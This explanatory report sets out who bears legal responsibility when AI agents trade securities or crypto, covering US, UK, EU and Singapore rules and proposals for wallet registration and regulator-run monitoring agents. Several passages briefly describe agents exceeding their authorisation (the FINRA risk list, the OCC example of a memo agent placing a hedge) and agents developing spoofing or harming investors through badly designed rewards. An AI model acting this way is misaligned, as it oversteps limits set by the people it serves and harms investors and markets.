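Nobody can fine or sue an AI agent, so responsibility for its trades has to fall on a person or a company. When a financial firm runs the agent, regulators in the US, the UK, the EU and Singapore take broadly the same view that the firm is responsible, as it would be for any other software it uses. Responsibility is less clear when a customer connects one company's agent to an account at another company. The customer chose the agent, the developer built it and the broker carried out its orders, so each can argue that the other two are to blame.

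One mistake can also raise several legal questions. If an agent loses $3,000 by repeatedly sending the same order, the questions include who bears the loss, whether anyone had a duty to block the orders, and whether a regulator will want to punish anyone. The answers could involve three different people.

### The customer

The customer bears most of the losses by contract. According to a law firm's analysis on LexBlog, Robinhood's disclosures treat an agent's investment decisions as the customer's own, and the customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades and for anything outside AI providers do with the data. If the agent sells 20 shares of a chip maker the day before the price recovers, the customer has no obvious claim against the broker.

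According to LexBlog, the same wording suggests that the customer is also responsible for any legal violations by the agent. That may hold between the customer and Robinhood, but their contract doesn't bind regulators or prosecutors, who have to prove a case against a particular person under the relevant law.

In the US, market manipulation cases, like spoofing cases, usually depend on what someone intended. But a broader rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and other derivatives, bans deceptive schemes that are intentional or reckless. Recklessness is probably easier than intent to prove against an agent's owner. Suppose a broker warns a customer twice that their agent keeps placing large orders and cancelling them, and the customer leaves it running. The customer never planned to mislead anyone, but ignoring two warnings looks reckless. If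 the agent does the same thing on its first night, before anyone has noticed, there may be nobody to charge. Hall (2026) points out more generally, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, that securities law often assumes an identifiable human who decided, intended and stayed in control.

A customer whose agent spoofs by accident is at more risk under UK law than under US law, because the UK's civil rules on market abuse, which it took over from the EU, don't always require the regulator to prove intent.

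### The broker

According to Finder, Robinhood says it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. The US market access rule still requires brokers to control the orders that customers send to the market through them. Robinhood's disclaimer mostly concerns how an agent reaches a decision, while the rule applies to the resulting order, whether a person or software wrote it.

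So a broker can truthfully disclaim any knowledge of an agent's reasoning and still break the rule by letting 500 duplicate orders through. The disclaimer wouldn't help, because the Securities Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with it. But the rule doesn't make the broker responsible for a bad investment that the customer can afford.

The rule also has a gap for retail brokers. Many of them have no direct access to an exchange and pass their customers' orders to a larger trading firm. That firm must run the checks on any orders it sends to an exchange, but it knows even less about the agent than the retail broker does.

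This table applies the US rules to an outside agent that a customer has connected to a brokerage account.

| What the agent does | Who answers for it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Sells shares just before they recover | The customer, who bears the loss | Whether the developer was giving investment advice |
| Sends the same order 500 times | The broker with market access, which must have controls to block likely duplicates | Who pays for the orders that get through |
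| Places large orders and cancels them to move the price | Anyone who intended this or recklessly allowed it | Whether such a person exists |
| Passes the customer's holdings to another company | The developer, under its own terms and any privacy law that applies | Whether the broker should have released so much data |

Of brokers' other duties, Regulation Best Interest is the hardest to apply here. It requires a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer to act in that customer's best interest. If Claude or ChatGPT suggests a share through an outside connection, Robinhood can argue that it made no recommendation. That argument is weaker for Robinhood's in-app agents, because the company chooses which models to offer and presents the result as its own product. A customer comparing the two might not notice any difference in the advice.

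### The House letter and the SEC's answer

On 23 June 2026, seven House Democrats sent the SEC a letter with 13 questions about this problem (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent alters or limits any of a broker's duties, from Regulation Best Interest to record-keeping. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register, what liability developers bear, and whether Congress needs to pass new law.

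The letter also asks whether the SEC has required or recommended funding limits, position limits, order-size limits, approval procedures, transaction logs or restrictions on what a model can read. The market access rule covers order size, and the rules on brokers' records cover much of the logging. No SEC rule clearly requires the other items, so Robinhood's separate account for agents seems to be a design choice that another broker could leave out.

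Foster and Sherman asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by 13 August. It notes that such a letter lacks the force of a subpoena, that the signatories belong to the minority party, and that agencies often reply to members of Congress privately. The lack of a public reply is therefore weak evidence about the SEC's views.

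Before the letter, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) gave the closest thing to an answer in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. As elmerdata.ai objects, this settles only the easy case, where a broker builds and ships the agent itself. When a customer connects an outside agent, it's unclear who deployed it.

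A reasonable reading is that the broker deploys the connection and the customer deploys the agent. A duplicate order would then be the fault of Robinhood's order tool if the tool turned one request into two orders, or of the agent if it submitted the same request twice. In the second case, the broker might still have had to block the second order. This reading fits the chairman's wording, but no court or regulator has adopted it.

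SEC officials seem in no hurry to say more. In February, when a senator asked SEC Chair Atkins about guardrails for agents at banks and brokers, he replied that "people are still experimenting", according to FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*. In October, the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to wait for regulators, whose guidance might be "too limited and too late", according to *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026).

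### FINRA's list of agent risks

FINRA has been more specific about what worries it. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, gives seven risks:

- An agent may act without a person checking or approving the action.
- It may go beyond what the user intended or authorised.
- Its reasoning may run over so many steps that nobody can trace the result.
- It may store, disclose or misuse sensitive data.
- A general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge for a financial task.
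- A badly designed reward may lead it to harm investors, firms or markets.
- It shares the usual faults of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts.

Ruppert also describes six kinds of agent that brokers have begun to explore. Five do work such as customer service, programming or fraud detection. The sixth analyses markets, forms strategies and executes trades.

The list creates no new duties. FINRA says its rules are technology-neutral and continue to apply when a broker uses AI, so a broker whose own agent exceeds its authority is responsible under the ordinary supervision rules. But the list concerns agents that brokers use in their own business. It doesn't settle how much a broker must do about a customer's agent exceeding its authority when the broker has never seen the agent's instructions.

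### Advisers and fund managers

An investment adviser who uses an agent on clients' behalf can't easily blame the software. US advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means acting with care and putting the client's interests first. If an adviser's agent moves a cautious retired client's money into chip makers' shares, the adviser has to explain why the portfolio didn't match the client's needs, because the client hired the adviser.

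In the 2027 fiscal year, SEC examiners plan to check whether algorithms produce advice that fits investors' profiles or stated strategies, and whether a firm's controls match what it has told investors, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*. A fund that advertises human review of every trade could therefore get into trouble with the SEC if its reviewer approves 1,000 trades a day without reading them, even if the trades make money.

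The second check depends on what the firm chooses to promise. A fund that plainly tells investors an agent trades without review has made an accurate disclosure. It still owes them a duty of care, but no SEC rule sets how many trades a person must review or how large an agent's orders may be.

### When the developer might be an adviser or a broker

AI companies have so far worked largely outside securities regulation, as Foster and Sherman complain. Whether they can remain outside it depends on definitions that Congress wrote in 1934 and 1940.

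Under the Investment Advisers Act, an adviser is roughly anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. A company that charges $20 a month for a general chatbot may meet this definition, because the chatbot will discuss shares if asked. The company can argue that it sells a writing and research tool, and that advice about shares is a tiny part of its use. It might also cite the act's exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court held in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) covers a newsletter that gives every reader the same impersonal advice.

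An agent connected to a brokerage account is harder to fit into the exclusion because its advice can be highly personal. For example, it might read one customer's holdings and propose selling 20 of that customer's 40 shares. The customer's instructions probably matter too. If the customer tells the agent to trim any holding above 10% back to 8%, the customer has made the investment decision and the agent only calculates the trades. If the customer tells it to look for opportunities overnight, the agent does the work of a paid portfolio manager. The same product can follow both kinds of instruction, so the developer's legal status could depend on which kind its customers give.

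LexBlog notes that even if the agent does give investment advice, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool to customers. It expects the SEC may settle this case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation. Mondaq's *SEC Division Of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda* reports that by December 2025 Daly had raised the same questions, asking when an AI system might itself need to register and who should be liable when its advice is wrong. Registering the system rather than the company would be odd, because a program has no money to pay a fine.

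The Securities Exchange Act defines a broker as someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for other people. In deciding who qualifies, courts have considered factors such as whether a company handles customers' money or earns a commission on each trade. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee and passes orders to a registered broker has a fairly good case that it isn't a broker itself. Taking 0.1% of every trade instead would weaken that case and give the developer a reason to build an agent that trades too often.

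Atkins wants the SEC to consider further how the broker definition applies to crypto, where software may be the only intermediary between the customer and the market. He notes that one program can now execute a trade, manage the collateral and settle the transaction within seconds, jobs that US law divides among separately regulated firms.

A developer that registered as an adviser would owe customers a fiduciary duty. It would also have to keep records and disclose conflicts of interest, such as a payment from a fund company whose products the agent favours. Many developers would probably block their models from trading rather than accept those duties for every user, so some customers would lose a service they like.

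The same questions arise in futures markets, which have a different regulator, the CFTC. In March 2026, it set up a task force to develop a framework for new products that include "artificial intelligence and autonomous systems", according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Chairman Selig Announces Formation Of New Innovation Task Force* (2026). In October, Selig publicly asked who should register, who is liable, and whether firms need "know your agent" checks. The phrase echoes the "know your customer" rules, which make financial firms confirm who they are dealing with. Such checks could help with liability, because a broker that knows which agent is trading and who owns it can at least find the responsible person, but they wouldn't settle how much that person owes. CFTC staff reminded firms in a December 2024 letter that existing requirements apply to AI, but LexBlog notes that the letter didn't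 explain how rules about intent apply to an autonomous system.

### Banks that run their own agents

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, which became the standard guidance on model risk for US banks. It set out how banks should test, document and monitor their models. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new text as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

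SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical or financial theory behind it. Suppose a bank's trading agent calls a statistical model to forecast volatility, decides to sell bonds, and sends the order through a gateway that rejects anything above $10 million. The guidance covers the volatility model but not the agent that uses the forecast, and probably not the gateway that limits the agent's orders.

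Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC states that failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. Banks must still follow laws on consumer protection and sound banking. Examiners have been asking about agents under the existing frameworks for outside suppliers and operational risk. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, lists questions about what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions and how it would shut them down.

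In April, the three agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". They don't appear to have published it by early December. The FDIC published a request in late November that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows that the request is about how the agency examines banks' computer systems.

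The OCC has partly filled the gap by itself. On 4 November, it published a framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026. The framework has 16 components, and its main principle is that controls should get stronger as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

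The OCC also suggests in its framework that banks define an agent's permitted uses in testable terms. Examiners may treat activity outside those uses as a control failure, even if the action looks reasonable. For example, they could fault a bank if an agent approved to write research memos placed a hedge instead, even if the hedge was sensible and made money. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that a single test before launch may not be enough for systems whose behaviour changes with model updates or new prompts.

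The framework imposes no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, so a state bank under the Fed or the FDIC has no equivalent document from its own regulator. A bank's brokerage arm answers mainly to the SEC and FINRA.

### Named senior managers

The UK goes further than most countries in holding individuals responsible. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a financial firm has to give named people responsibility for particular parts of its business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can take action against the responsible manager, but it has to show that the manager didn't take the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

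In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 after a technology failure. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca hadn't taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier that did the work. No AI was involved, but the same reasoning would easily apply to a manager who let a trading desk use an outside company's AI agent and relied on that company's assurances.

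Firms that trade by algorithm must also certify each year that certain staff are fit for their jobs, including people who approve a new trading algorithm or a significant change to one. The government proposed in 2025 to replace the statutory basis of certification with more flexible rules. The certification duty is awkward to apply to a system that edits itself. If a meta agent changes another agent's prompt and the change takes effect automatically, nobody approved that change. The sensible answer is to hold the person who approved the automatic process responsible for the changes it allows, which gives that person a strong reason to limit what the process can change.

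In November 2026, four leading UK regulators confirmed that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for their use and for complying with existing law (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). This is close to the American position, except that a UK regulator investigating a financial firm can start with a document naming the manager in charge.

Singapore also puts the duty on boards and senior management, though so far less strictly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on the risks of AI, including AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. They would have 12 months to adjust. The authority's guidelines aren't law, but it considers how well a firm follows them when it judges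 the firm's risk management.

The closest US equivalent is the chief executive's annual certification under the market access rule, but in the Knight Capital case the SEC penalized the firm rather than its chief executive.

### The EU's trading rules and its AI Act

In the EU, responsibility for an agent's trades is set mainly by the rules on algorithmic trading, which hold an investment firm responsible even for algorithms from outside suppliers. Some firms let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the firm's name, which the EU calls direct electronic access. The firm must then check that the client is suitable, limit the client's trading and monitor the orders, and it remains responsible for those orders. For these clients, EU law gives a clearer answer than the SEC has given about connected agents. But an ordinary retail app usually doesn't count as direct electronic access,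 and a private person who runs an agent on their own savings generally isn't an investment firm. Responsibility in the retail case is therefore nearly as unsettled in Europe as in the US.

The EU's AI Act adds little for systems that trade or manage portfolios. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses that doesn't include either activity. The financial uses on the list are assessing people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Developers of large general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, such as documenting how they built the model, but these don't make them responsible for a customer's losses.

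A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, but it does not cover trading losses. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An investor who loses €5,000 through a faulty agent would have to rely on contract law, and on terms that the developer wrote.

### Registering wallets that agents control

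The biggest gap is in crypto, where an agent with its own wallet may operate without a broker, adviser or bank. A 2025 post on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff give their own views, proposed registering wallets that agents control and capping their value. Registration would give investigators a name, and the cap would limit how much one agent could lose or steal.

A program can create a new wallet in a fraction of a second at no cost, so an agent with a $10,000 cap per wallet could hold $1 million in 100 wallets. The cap has to apply to the owner's total across all wallets, and nobody can calculate that total unless each wallet is linked to its owner.

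Enforcement is the main difficulty. A blockchain records that a valid key signed a transaction, but not whether a person or an agent used the key. Honest owners would register, but others could pretend to be trading by hand. Supervisors would have more success where crypto connects to ordinary finance. An exchange that turns tokens into dollars already has to identify its customers. It could also ask them whether an agent controls the wallet and refuse business above the cap, which would catch many careless owners but few determined criminals.

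A cap on the value an agent holds also has to account for unsolicited transfers, like the tokens that strangers sent Lobstar Wilde. If exceeding the cap froze the wallet, anyone could disable an agent by sending it tokens. A daily limit on outgoing transfers avoids this problem. It would also have helped Lobstar Wilde's owner more than registration, since his identity was already public.

Even so, registration is worth trying for larger wallets. It would fill a gap in existing rules, and supervisors could drop it if few people complied.

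### Agents run by regulators

Present rules also deal poorly with harm that no single firm can see. *The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 paper, proposes four layers of supervision to address this. Control modules sit beside each model, and the firm collects their reports and enforces its own policy. The regulator runs agents that monitor the whole sector for collusion and instability. Independent auditors check the other three layers. The paper illustrates the design with trading agents that develop spoofing without being told to.

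The first two layers are close to what a careful firm would do anyway, and auditors already exist, so the new element is the regulator's own agents. Only someone who can see every account would notice that 1,000 of them are about to sell the same share. US regulators can already reconstruct such trading from the Consolidated Audit Trail, but not until the next day. A regulator's agent would need the data within seconds, which would cost more and create a very attractive target for thieves.

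False alarms would be a problem even for an accurate system. If a regulator's agent checked a million accounts a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would raise 1,000 false alerts a day, more than a small team could check properly. The regulator might then be tempted to let the agent act on its own alerts. A mistaken halt could cost healthy firms money, and it's unclear whether they could claim compensation from the regulator. If the regulator's agents ran on the same commercial models as the traders' agents, they might also miss the same problems.

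A regulator could get much of the benefit at lower risk by starting with agents that only read and report. They could search the previous day's records for groups of accounts that trade alike, and a person would decide what to do about them. These searches would show supervisors which brokers' customers depend on the same model, but they wouldn't stop a crash in progress. None of the rules described here requires anyone to collect that information about shared models.
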